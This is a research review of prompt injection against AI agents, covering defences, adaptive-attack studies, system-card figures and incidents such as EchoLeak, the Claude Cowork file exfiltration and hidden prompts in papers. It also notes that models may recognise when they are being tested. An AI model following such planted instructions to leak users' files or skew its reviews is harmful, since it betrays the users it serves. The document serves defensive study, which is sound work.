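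There is also a theoretical argument that protection should carry over from text to speech. *The Alignment Curse* supposes that a model represents spoken and written versions of the same content in nearly the same way. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence is at most δ and the model gives an unsafe response to text with probability at most ε, then the probability of an unsafe response to audio is at most

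ε + √(δ/2)

The second term limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two distributions. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.02, the limit is 11%, which is not very reassuring. Lowering it to 2% would require a δ of 0.0002. The paper derives this limit for jailbreaks and leaves experiments to future work. The limit also doesn't cover imperceptible signals, because an attacker can choose a signal that makes the model represent the audio differently from its words.

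Evidence on agents that take audio input is limited. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests eleven audio-capable models with tools in a sandbox, but it mainly studies attacks, and a language model judged the outcomes. The direct comparison of text and speech covers only two models, and neither was tested in a live conversation where a stranger's voice can mix with the user's.

### Changing the format

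Turning every file into text would let a firm use the protections developers have built for text, such as marking untrusted passages and screening them for commands. But it would discard tone of voice, background sounds and much of a page's layout, and it could make an injection more effective. *Render Before Reading* suggests that many models would be more likely to follow a command once it was copied out of a photograph into text, though its experiments only covered the opposite conversion, from text to images. For PDFs, extracting the stored text layer also picks up text that isn't visible on the page. Running character recognition on an image of the page avoids this, but it still passes on any visible instructions.

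Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose a defence called Pictionary, which turns untrusted text into images. In tests on three models with three attacks, the attack success rate was 3.6% on each model with Pictionary, compared with 12.5% to 32.1% with a filter that rewrites suspicious documents. The attacks had not been optimised against either defence. Pictionary does not help when the input is already an image, such as a scanned invoice or the screenshots an agent works from.

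Converting tool results to images mainly makes models less accurate at reading exact characters. Success on customer-service tasks fell by only about one to two percentage points when every tool result was converted. On 100 programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 did as well as before, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. One misread character can break an edit to a program, and it could also make an account number wrong. Images also cost more to process, but the total cost never more than doubled in these tests.

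Adding random noise to a file is a cruder way to disrupt an instruction. Hong and colleagues compared it with other defences on a benchmark of images, audio and video. In the table, "correct" is the share of the user's questions that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered correctly, and "followed" is the share of attacks it followed at least partly:

| Defence | Audio: correct, clean | Audio: correct, attacked | Audio: followed | Image: correct, clean | Image: correct, attacked | Image: followed |
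|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 25.9% | 18.4% | 51.7% | 42.6% | 4.8% |
| Instruction to ignore attacks | 58.3% | 20.2% | 23.7% | 50.6% | 40.9% | 6.6% |
| Added noise | 34.5% | 33.7% | 0% | 39.1% | 37.1% | 0% |
| ARGUS | 59.4% | 33.1% | 0.1% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 57.1% | 54.0% | 0% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 0% |
| SecOPD | 59.4% | 58.5% | 0% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 0% |
| ERASE | 61.2% | 60.1% | 0% | 52.0% | 54.1% | 0% |

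Noise stopped the injections in sound and images but also destroyed much of what the user needed. It doesn't work reliably on video, where it raised the share of attacks that the 7B version of the model followed from 18.7% to 35.8%. A written warning to ignore attacks also led the model to follow more of them in both formats in the table.

*ARGUS* (2025) instead adjusts the model's internal representations while it runs, to steer it back towards the user's request. In Hong and colleagues' test, this blocked the spoken commands, but most of the damage to the model's answers remained. The audio version also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 74.8% to 3.3%. These measurements come from a rival group, so ARGUS might perform better if its own developers set it up.

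ERASE, Hong and colleagues' own method, trains the model on pairs of files. In one, the injected part is blank, and in the other, it is intact. A frozen copy of the original model reads the blanked file *x̄*, while the model in training reads the attacked file *x* and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, training reduces

KL( *p*(next token | *x̄*, answer so far) ‖ *q*(next token | *x*, answer so far) )

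where *p* is the frozen copy's probability distribution, *q* is the trained model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The trained model thus learns to answer as if the injection were silence or white space. Developers need to know where the injection is during training, but not afterwards.

Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, both developed for text, also did well when Hong and colleagues applied them to these media. So the training methods seem to carry over, even where resistance learned from text may not. But the comparison used only two open models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and fixed attacks that asked for random strings. Each injection also occupied one clearly bounded region, which suits a method that learns from blanked regions. Adding noise might work better against an imperceptible signal, which depends on fine detail, than against a sentence in large type, but this benchmark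 tests only readable and audible commands.

A program could also remove the injection before the model reads the file. ARGUS tried this with editing models for images and video, but in December 2025 it reported finding no model that could edit ambient audio.

### Screening images, pages and documents

A screening program inspects a file and stops the task if it finds an attack. It has to inspect the version the model will receive, because some instructions become readable only after the software shrinks the image.

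Zhang, Zhong and colleagues measured how well two guards blocked attacks and how often they raised false alarms. DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, reduced the attack success rate from 92.0% to 60.9% for the screenshot-only agent and from 89.3% to 70.4% for the agent with the list of elements. On harmless pages, it stopped 5 of 60 runs with the first agent and 43 of 60 with the second. SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, reduced the attack success rates to 24.3% and 15.9% and raised no false alarms on those pages. But nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity, which is a weak indicator of whether a page is malicious.

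Fine-tuning WARD, a small detector, on the pop-ups in the benchmark stopped all of those attacks. But it also made WARD flag 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% for the other, compared with 1.1% before. WARD had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

Document screening works better when the program examines the PDF itself and not just the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) generated 29,322 PDFs, 9,774 of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a widely used text classifier, missed many of these when given only the extracted text. A detector that combined the text with features of the file's structure correctly classified 95.9% of a test set of 973 malicious files and 973 harmless counterparts.

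Even that accuracy could mean many false alarms in an office. If the errors were evenly divided, the detector would flag about 4% of harmless files, or about 40 in every 1,000 genuine invoices. The benchmark also contains only one-page, computer-generated files and no scans. A simpler detector got a perfect score by picking up accidental traces of how the team had made the files, so high scores on synthetic documents can be misleading. Thienpreecha and Subramanian don't claim that their own detector would work as well on real documents.

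### Comparing two readings of one file

A program can read a file in two ways and look for disagreements, for example by comparing a PDF's text layer with character recognition on the page, or a web page's code with what the browser displays. Lan and Kaul used the web version as the first stage of their browser defence. The check takes about 0.02 milliseconds, but on its own it missed 86.9% of semantic attacks, which rely on the meaning of the text and can be fully visible.

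A second reading helps most when its errors are independent of the first's. If each reading has a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the chance that both accept it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. *Hallucination as Exploit*, by Zhang and colleagues, multiplies error rates this way for checks on what a screenshot shows. The result is too low if an attacker controls both sources, as a PDF's author does. In the worst case, the two checks always fail together and the chance stays at 5%.

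For audio, *Beyond Text* (2025) proposes comparing a model's response to a recording with its response to the transcript. This might reveal a signal that people can't hear, because a separate transcription program would probably leave it out. But a siren, an angry tone or an ordinary transcription error would also make the responses differ.

The same difficulty affects PDFs, where garbled scans and unusual fonts often cause harmless mismatches. Liu and Ming's scanner looks for the structures used in their 25 kinds of file, and it flagged all 25. They had designed it around those files, so the result doesn't show how it would handle new mismatches or how many genuine invoices it would wrongly flag.

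## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Researchers have tested many published defences against prompt injection only by running a list of known attacks and counting how many succeed. A scanner that flags the 25 kinds of file it was designed around has passed the same kind of easy test. A real attacker can study the defence, try an attack, see what happens and try again.

### Why a fixed list flatters a defence

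Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a public list. Its developers can truthfully report an attack success rate of 1%. But an attacker with access to the same filter can test every attack on the list, find the one that works and send only that one. The success rate against firms that use the filter is then close to 100%.

The attacks on a test list are also old. They were listed because they worked on some earlier model, and developers have since read about them and often trained models on them. In most uses of machine learning, a model overfitted to familiar examples is still partly useful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that security is different, because real attacks will inevitably differ from the ones in the test.

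They propose assuming, as cryptographers have since the nineteenth century, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of resources. Even then, a test can only show that a defence is broken. If every attack fails, the defence may be sound, or the testers may have missed an attack that works.

According to SecurityBrief, a technology news site, Google found in its own tests of Gemini that standard defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against attacks that adapted.

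### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using methods they expected to work on each one. All the methods repeat the same cycle: propose attacks, score the results, then keep and revise the most promising attempts. Software ran the cycle in most of the tests. The group also held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people ran it by hand.

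Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, for example, spotlighting let through as little as 1% and Meta-SecAlign 2%. These are the results of the automated adaptive attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
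| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a protective text to the prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text for attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text disrupts a secret test task | Every case |
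| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The percentages come from several benchmarks, so they don't show which defence is best. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, each percentage is the share of 80 scenarios in which the search eventually found an attack that worked, not the success rate for a single email.

People did better than automated search. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% of cases and the competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The competitors also beat all 40 challenges in the competition and produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting alone. Researchers had learned to expect the opposite from image recognition, where simple programs break defences far more reliably than people do. A developer who tests a language model only with automated attacks may therefore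 miss attacks that a patient person would find.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The search against the screening programs had access to each program's confidence score, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Nasr and colleagues also put no limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. An attacker who emails an invoice to a bookkeeper can't see the assistant's scores, reasoning or tool calls, but he may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it. Secrecy would not have protected MELON much, since an attack that made no use of how it works still succeeded 76% of the time.

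The study's results apply less to some of the other approaches. None of the 12 defences it tested works like CaMeL, which enforces a separation in ordinary software. The three that rely on training used fixed or fairly weak attacks, whereas GPT-Red and SecPO search for new attacks during training. Nasr and colleagues write that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. They also see some value in screening programs, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

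### Public competitions

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around an assistant much like the bookkeeper's. The assistant summarised a user's email, answered questions about it and could send messages. Competitors wrote emails intended to make it send a message the user had not asked for. An entry succeeded only if the software retrieved the email, the defences missed it and the assistant called the mail tool with the right details.

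In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. They knew in general terms which defence they faced and learned which steps had succeeded, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies. This made them more like real outsiders than attackers who can read the agent's reasoning are, though a real outsider would get less feedback.

The attempts contained 208,095 different messages. About 29,000 of these triggered the mail tool, and about 3,000 also got past the defences and did everything the attacker needed. That is only 1.4% of the messages, but it still gave the attackers thousands that worked.

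Attackers who adapt can get past screening in fewer attempts than its detection rate suggests. Text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of attacks, while a language model asked to judge each email caught 99.4%. The language model therefore missed roughly a fiftieth or less of what the classifiers missed, so attackers sending messages at random would have needed at least 50 times as many attempts to get past it. They needed only five to six times as many. The comparison is rough, because an email also had to trigger the tool, but it is consistent with attackers learning from their failures.

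Combining several defences considerably reduced attackers' success. Between the rounds, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, as a company would after an incident.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the attacks on other models, choosing ones that had done well on older tests. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. On the older tests, attacks on Meta-SecAlign had succeeded less than 5% of the time. Its published attack success rates now vary with the test, and include 2% on AgentDojo's fixed list, 32% on messages that people wrote to beat other models, and 96% under attacks that adapted to it.

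Adapted versions of the messages also worked outside email, succeeding 37% of the time on a simple coding agent and 28% to 45% of the time on file-management tasks. The group also used a catalogue of the successful techniques to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. So knowledge from one competition is of some help in attacking later models, though much less against GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two.

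Gray Swan, a security company, runs the competitions that developers cite most. It calls them arenas and turns the attacks found there into benchmarks for later models. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark tests agents that use tools, and the newer IPI Arena covers indirect prompt injection in coding, computer use and tool use. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, the Gray Swan competition that ran at about the same time as theirs tested models without added defences, and its data remain unpublished. Keeping the attacks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how strong the attacks are.

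Once Gray Swan has selected the attacks, the benchmark is a fixed list again. It is much better than most, because people wrote the attacks to beat capable models. But testing a model released in September on attacks from the previous spring doesn't test it against attackers who have studied that model.

### What developers report about released models

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and known risks. Recent cards give attack success rates for several surfaces, the settings in which an agent works, such as a browser or a coding tool. A rate means little unless the reader knows the surface, the number of attempts and whether the developer's safeguards were on.

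The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's figures on Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark. Anthropic published separate browser results for the same model. VentureBeat, another technology news site, reported on Claude Opus 4.6 and later gave its reading of the card for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the figures for the GPT models come from OpenAI.

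| Model | Surface | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool use (Gray Swan) | 1 / 10 / 100 | Not specified | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Up to 100 per scenario, counted per attack | Off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
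| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Counted per attempt | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not specified | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not specified | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, computer use, tool use (Gray Swan) | 15 | Not specified | 27.0% |
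| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, computer use, tool use (Gray Swan) | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The environment a model works in can affect its resistance to attack more than the choice of model does. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but attacks eventually succeeded in most scenarios with a graphical interface. A firm that chose it for desktop use based on the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk.

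In the browser, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and switching off the model's extended reasoning as well brought it to zero in all 129 scenarios. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's older safeguards reduced the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also lowered the rates for three other Claude models from between 12.0% and 13.8% to between 1.9% and 2.4%. Most of the protection in those tests therefore came from software around the model, even though the model had been trained against injections.

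Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent will meet. They aren't a random sample, because attackers look for the cases that the testers left out.

OpenAI compared its two models on the same 1,810 attacks, selected from competitions in early 2026 and supplied by an outside company. This makes the drop from 27.0% to 8.5% some of the better evidence of progress. However, some of the improvement may have come from safeguards rather than training, because OpenAI describes only the newer model as having its safeguards on and may have tested the older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, without them.

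Cheaper models in the same family can be considerably weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Its 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is nearly 14 times GPT-6 Astra's, assuming both models were given the same test. A company that runs an assistant on thousands of invoices a day has a strong financial reason to choose the cheaper model.

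### What repeated attempts add

Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5 show how well the formula for *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, describes a real test. Here *p* is 4.7%:

| Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts and far too high at 100. The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If the model never failed in 37% of the scenarios and failed on 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%, the average failure rate for a single attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker's chance of at least one success would be 34% after ten attempts but only 63% after 100, because by then the model would have failed in nearly all the scenarios where it can fail.

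This simple mixture matches all three figures almost exactly, though partly by luck. Three figures aren't enough to show that any scenario is safe, and the resistant ones might fail after 1,000 attempts. The attempts may also resemble one another, so that the hundredth adds little to the first 99. Regardless of these details, the formula with an average *p* gives an upper limit when difficulty varies.

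The same thing happened with Opus 4.6 and the graphical interface. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula predicts a successful attack within 25 attempts more than 99% of the time. Yet after 200 attempts without safeguards, attacks had still failed in over a fifth of the scenarios. The reported success rates after 200 attempts, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, match 11/14 and 8/14, which would fit a test with as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards stopped the attacks in three of them, and swapping a few scenarios could have changed the result considerably.

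The bookkeeper's firm most needs to know whether its own setup is easy to attack, and the average doesn't show that. A persistent supplier will get through an easy setup sooner than the average suggests, but may never get through a harder one. The firm can find out which it has only by testing its own assistant with its own tools and instructions.

How much a safeguard helps also depends on how persistent the attacker is. If 8.0% of attacks succeed, the browser rate for Opus 4.5 without safeguards, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average. At 1.4%, he would need about 71. The extra attempts are a real obstacle if each one is an invoice that a person may look at, but not if he can practise in private.

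### Why the figures don't make a ranking

Without safeguards, the success rate of browser attacks rose from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8, probably because Anthropic's attacks had improved faster than its models. In the comparison that VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.8 card, the rate fell with each generation, from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and was lowest for Claude Mythos Preview, at 5.9%.

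Mythos Preview's results vary considerably between tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for that model, gives an attack success rate on Gray Swan's 19 tool-use scenarios of 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100. Attacks in a browser, however, worked about one time in 17. In a later card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark but fell between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

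Published success rates are also hard to compare because they count different things. Anthropic's 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of attacks that succeeded in a test that allowed 100 attempts per scenario. It could mean that attackers succeeded once or twice in almost every scenario, or repeatedly in a few and never in the rest. Gray Swan's figures instead give the chance of at least one success within a stated number of attempts, averaged over the harmful actions attackers were trying to cause.

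The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra are both Gray Swan results after 15 attempts, but they can be compared fairly only if both models faced the same selection of attacks under the same conditions. Gray Swan keeps collecting attacks, so the selection may have changed, and the safeguards may also have differed. Each developer's comparison of its new model with its previous one is safer, because both numbers come from the same test.

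Developers also replace their tests. The GPT-5.5 card reported only one prompt-injection score, for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. The model scored 0.963 out of 1, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, so it did worse even on a fixed list of attacks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the security vendor NeuralTrust lists 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calling. OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card because recent models had saturated them, meaning their scores were too close to the top to tell them apart. That reason fits the connector test better than the function-calling test, where 0.910 leaves room for improvement. Anthropic likewise assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly on a new benchmark. Better tests are welcome, but each change makes it harder to track progress over several years.

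The cards also don't report results by file type. OpenAI groups its Gray Swan attacks by coding, computer use and tool use, and Anthropic has separate headings for surfaces such as coding and computer use, so neither gives a rate for PDFs, photographs or recordings. The image section of the GPT-6 Astra card tests how the model responds to users' forbidden requests that combine text and pictures, not how it responds to prompt injection.

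Computer use is the closest to a test of images, because computer-use agents usually work from screenshots. But a high attack success rate there could come from the images, the length of the task or the number of things the agent can click on. Comparing these surfaces therefore doesn't show how often a scanned invoice could mislead a bookkeeper's assistant.

### Is training closing the gap?

This record can be read as evidence that training works and is improving quickly. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Claude Opus, and by about two thirds between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Gray Swan's tool-use benchmark in late 2025, 100 attempts were enough to break the most resistant model in 63% of scenarios and rival models in up to 92%. Mythos Preview later brought the rate close to zero.

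There is also reason to expect this, because the large developers now train their models against programs that keep looking for new attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training, which it calls model hardening, significantly lowered attack success against Gemini without much effect on ordinary tasks. OpenAI credits the same approach for GPT-6 Astra's resistance. If the training improves faster than attackers do, successful attacks should become rare and expensive.

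The other reading is that the tests have fallen behind determined attackers. OpenAI uses its GPT-Red work both to train and to test its models, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with one style of attack. There is some support for this in the results. Between the two models, the failure rate fell about 18-fold on OpenAI's own indirect test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, but only about threefold on the attacks that Gray Swan supplied.

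Those two measurements count different things, but the repeated-attempts formula lets us compare them roughly. An 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts implies an average success rate of at least 0.59% per attempt, because 1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁵ is about 8.5%, and any variation in difficulty would make the true average higher. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore at least 2.8 times as effective against Astra as OpenAI's own, even with safeguards on. Gray Swan's attacks also came from competitions that ended months before Astra's release.

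Fifteen attempts is also few compared with *LLMail-Inject*, where participants averaged 550 each. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people beat challenges that automated attackers had not. A third worry is that models may notice when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has shown that this affects injection scores, but a model that takes a staged email for a test might treat it with more suspicion than a real one. Robustness also doesn't necessarily improve with every release. The same card reports regressions in jailbreak resistance, which OpenAI partly offset by making the models refuse more high-risk requests.

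The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different quantities. The comparisons within one card are good evidence that newer models are harder to attack than older ones, but poor evidence of how often a skilled person with weeks to spend would succeed against the newest. To measure that, a developer would need to follow Nasr and colleagues' recommendation to the industry and have people attack the current model, knowing exactly how its defences work and continuing after fifteen failed attempts.

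## What has happened in deployed systems

Tests of released models measure what an attacker can do under agreed conditions. There are three kinds of public reports about products in use. Most of the detailed reports describe an attack that researchers demonstrated and a flaw that the vendor then fixed. Others record instructions that people have planted where an AI system may read them, whether or not any system followed them. The rarest reports describe attacks that harmed an identifiable victim.

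### Two flaws in office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail and documents she can open and adding the most relevant passages to the model's context. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this with one email. If Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, an instruction in the email could make Copilot pass on whatever else was in the context. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the recipient did not have to do anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

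Copilot's permission system checked which documents the employee could open, and she was entitled to open them all. It did not stop a stranger's email from influencing what happened to them. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers say an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. David C's rule on lowering privileges would have forbidden that.

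The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own side, so customers had nothing to install or inspect. This makes it hard for them to know whether Microsoft closed one attack route or changed how Copilot treats all outside mail.

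Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but its statement depends on its ability to recognise such an attack in its records. About four months passed between the report of the vulnerability and the fix.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison described the Copilot flaw as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, whose fixes had evidently not protected Copilot.

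The second case involves a document given to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work that can open folders on the user's computer. Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In it, a user connects a folder of confidential property records and uploads a Word document, of the sort people share online, that is supposed to teach the agent how to analyse such records. Cowork follows an instruction hidden in the document and uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without asking the user for approval.

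Anthropic had anticipated this kind of theft and ran the agent's code in an isolated environment that blocked almost all outgoing traffic. The few permitted destinations included Anthropic's own service, and the control did not check whose account there would receive the data, so an attacker who was also an Anthropic customer could receive it. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, has since described the same problem more generally. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in some attacks, lists of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed.

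Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already found the weakness in Anthropic's ordinary chat service, and PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged the report without fixing the problem. Cowork later had the same weakness, and it also had access to people's folders.

PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a malicious guide for software developers also got Claude Opus 4.5 to send out customer records. One success is consistent with the low attack success rate in Anthropic's browser tests of that model, which used a different setting. It also shows why the isolation mattered, since the attack only had to get past the model once.

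Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was updating Cowork's isolated environment, according to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026). A personal blog post, rentierdigital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, dates a partial fix to mid-February, but this is weak evidence that the route is closed. Anthropic had also advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. Willison thought this was unfair to ask of people who aren't programmers. The bookkeeper might agree, since she would want an office agent precisely to work with her sensitive files.

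*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026. But researchers choose their targets and mostly publish their successes, so a rise in such reports could mean that agents have become weaker or that more people are looking for flaws.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

The clearest case involving PDFs comes from peer review, in which a conference or journal asks other scientists whether to publish a paper. Some reviewers give the PDF to a chatbot and ask it for a review. The reviewer is then the user, and the paper's author is the outsider. The reviewer assumes the chatbot reads the same page she sees.

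In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 papers contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Their authors came from 14 universities in eight countries, and most worked in computer science, according to The Japan Times. The papers were on arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts publicly, often before peer review.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search on 7 July using phrases known from papers with hidden prompts and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the AI to recommend acceptance, two asked for both, and three supplied an outline for a flattering review. The same searches found no such papers on four other preprint sites, and a Google Scholar search found none among published papers.

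Lin calls the figure a lower bound. A phrase search misses authors who used different words, as well as those who hid an instruction in the version they submitted but removed it before posting the paper publicly. The count also doesn't show that any of the 18 instructions affected a decision. In Lin's test, the hidden text made no difference when the user explicitly asked the AI for criticism.

Some authors defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin replies that a trap needs only a neutral request that reveals AI use, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. Lin also notes that many were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

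The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) updated its *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025 so that hiding a prompt in a paper to get a favourable review counts as scientific misconduct. It rejected the excuse that its reviewers were not allowed to use AI anyway, and compared authors who hide prompts to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who is forbidden to take one. ICML found hidden prompts in a handful of papers it had already accepted. It reported the authors to its board but did not revoke the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away and people had probably booked their travel.

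Under the 2026 policy of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a hidden prompt that leads to a positive AI-written review is "a form of collusion". ICML's rule depends on what the author intended, while ICLR's also requires the prompt to have worked, which is much harder for a conference to establish.

Job applicants had earlier hidden instructions in their CVs. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the use of hidden instructions in papers an "obvious extension" of this practice. CVs are harder to study because applicants send them privately to employers and there is no public archive of them.

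### Conferences use the same method

ICML's 2025 statement allowed one use of hidden prompts, to detect reviewers who rely on AI. The following year, its organisers put such prompts in every submission. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For each paper, software drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain the right pair by accident. A person then checked every match to make sure that the reviewer hadn't just been pointing out the hidden text.

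ICML had assigned each reviewer to one of two policies, and it acted only against those who had agreed to use no AI at all. The organisers found that 506 of these reviewers had used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer attached to the paper had broken the rule. ICML requires many authors to review in return for having their own work considered. These rejections were for reviewers' use of AI, not for hiding instructions in papers.

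The violation was more common than the 1% figure suggests. That figure is a share of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were allowed some use of AI. The method was also easy to evade, because it was publicly known for almost the entire review period and a reviewer could remove the hidden text or rewrite the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that they caught only the most careless reviewers.

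The result also shows prompt injection working at a scale few demonstrations approach, though the organisers don't discuss this. They were outsiders to the conversation between a reviewer and her chatbot, yet their instruction in a PDF changed the chatbot's answer against her interests. This happened 795 times with ordinary AI tools, and each time the reviewer submitted the text without noticing.

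Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers had also tested leading models, and most of them followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Developers' system cards report low attack success rates, but those mostly concern harmful actions, such as sending private data to a stranger. Two odd phrases in a review do no obvious harm, and a model could easily take the request for a formatting rule. Evidently, a model that resists dangerous instructions can still let a stranger influence its summary or assessment.

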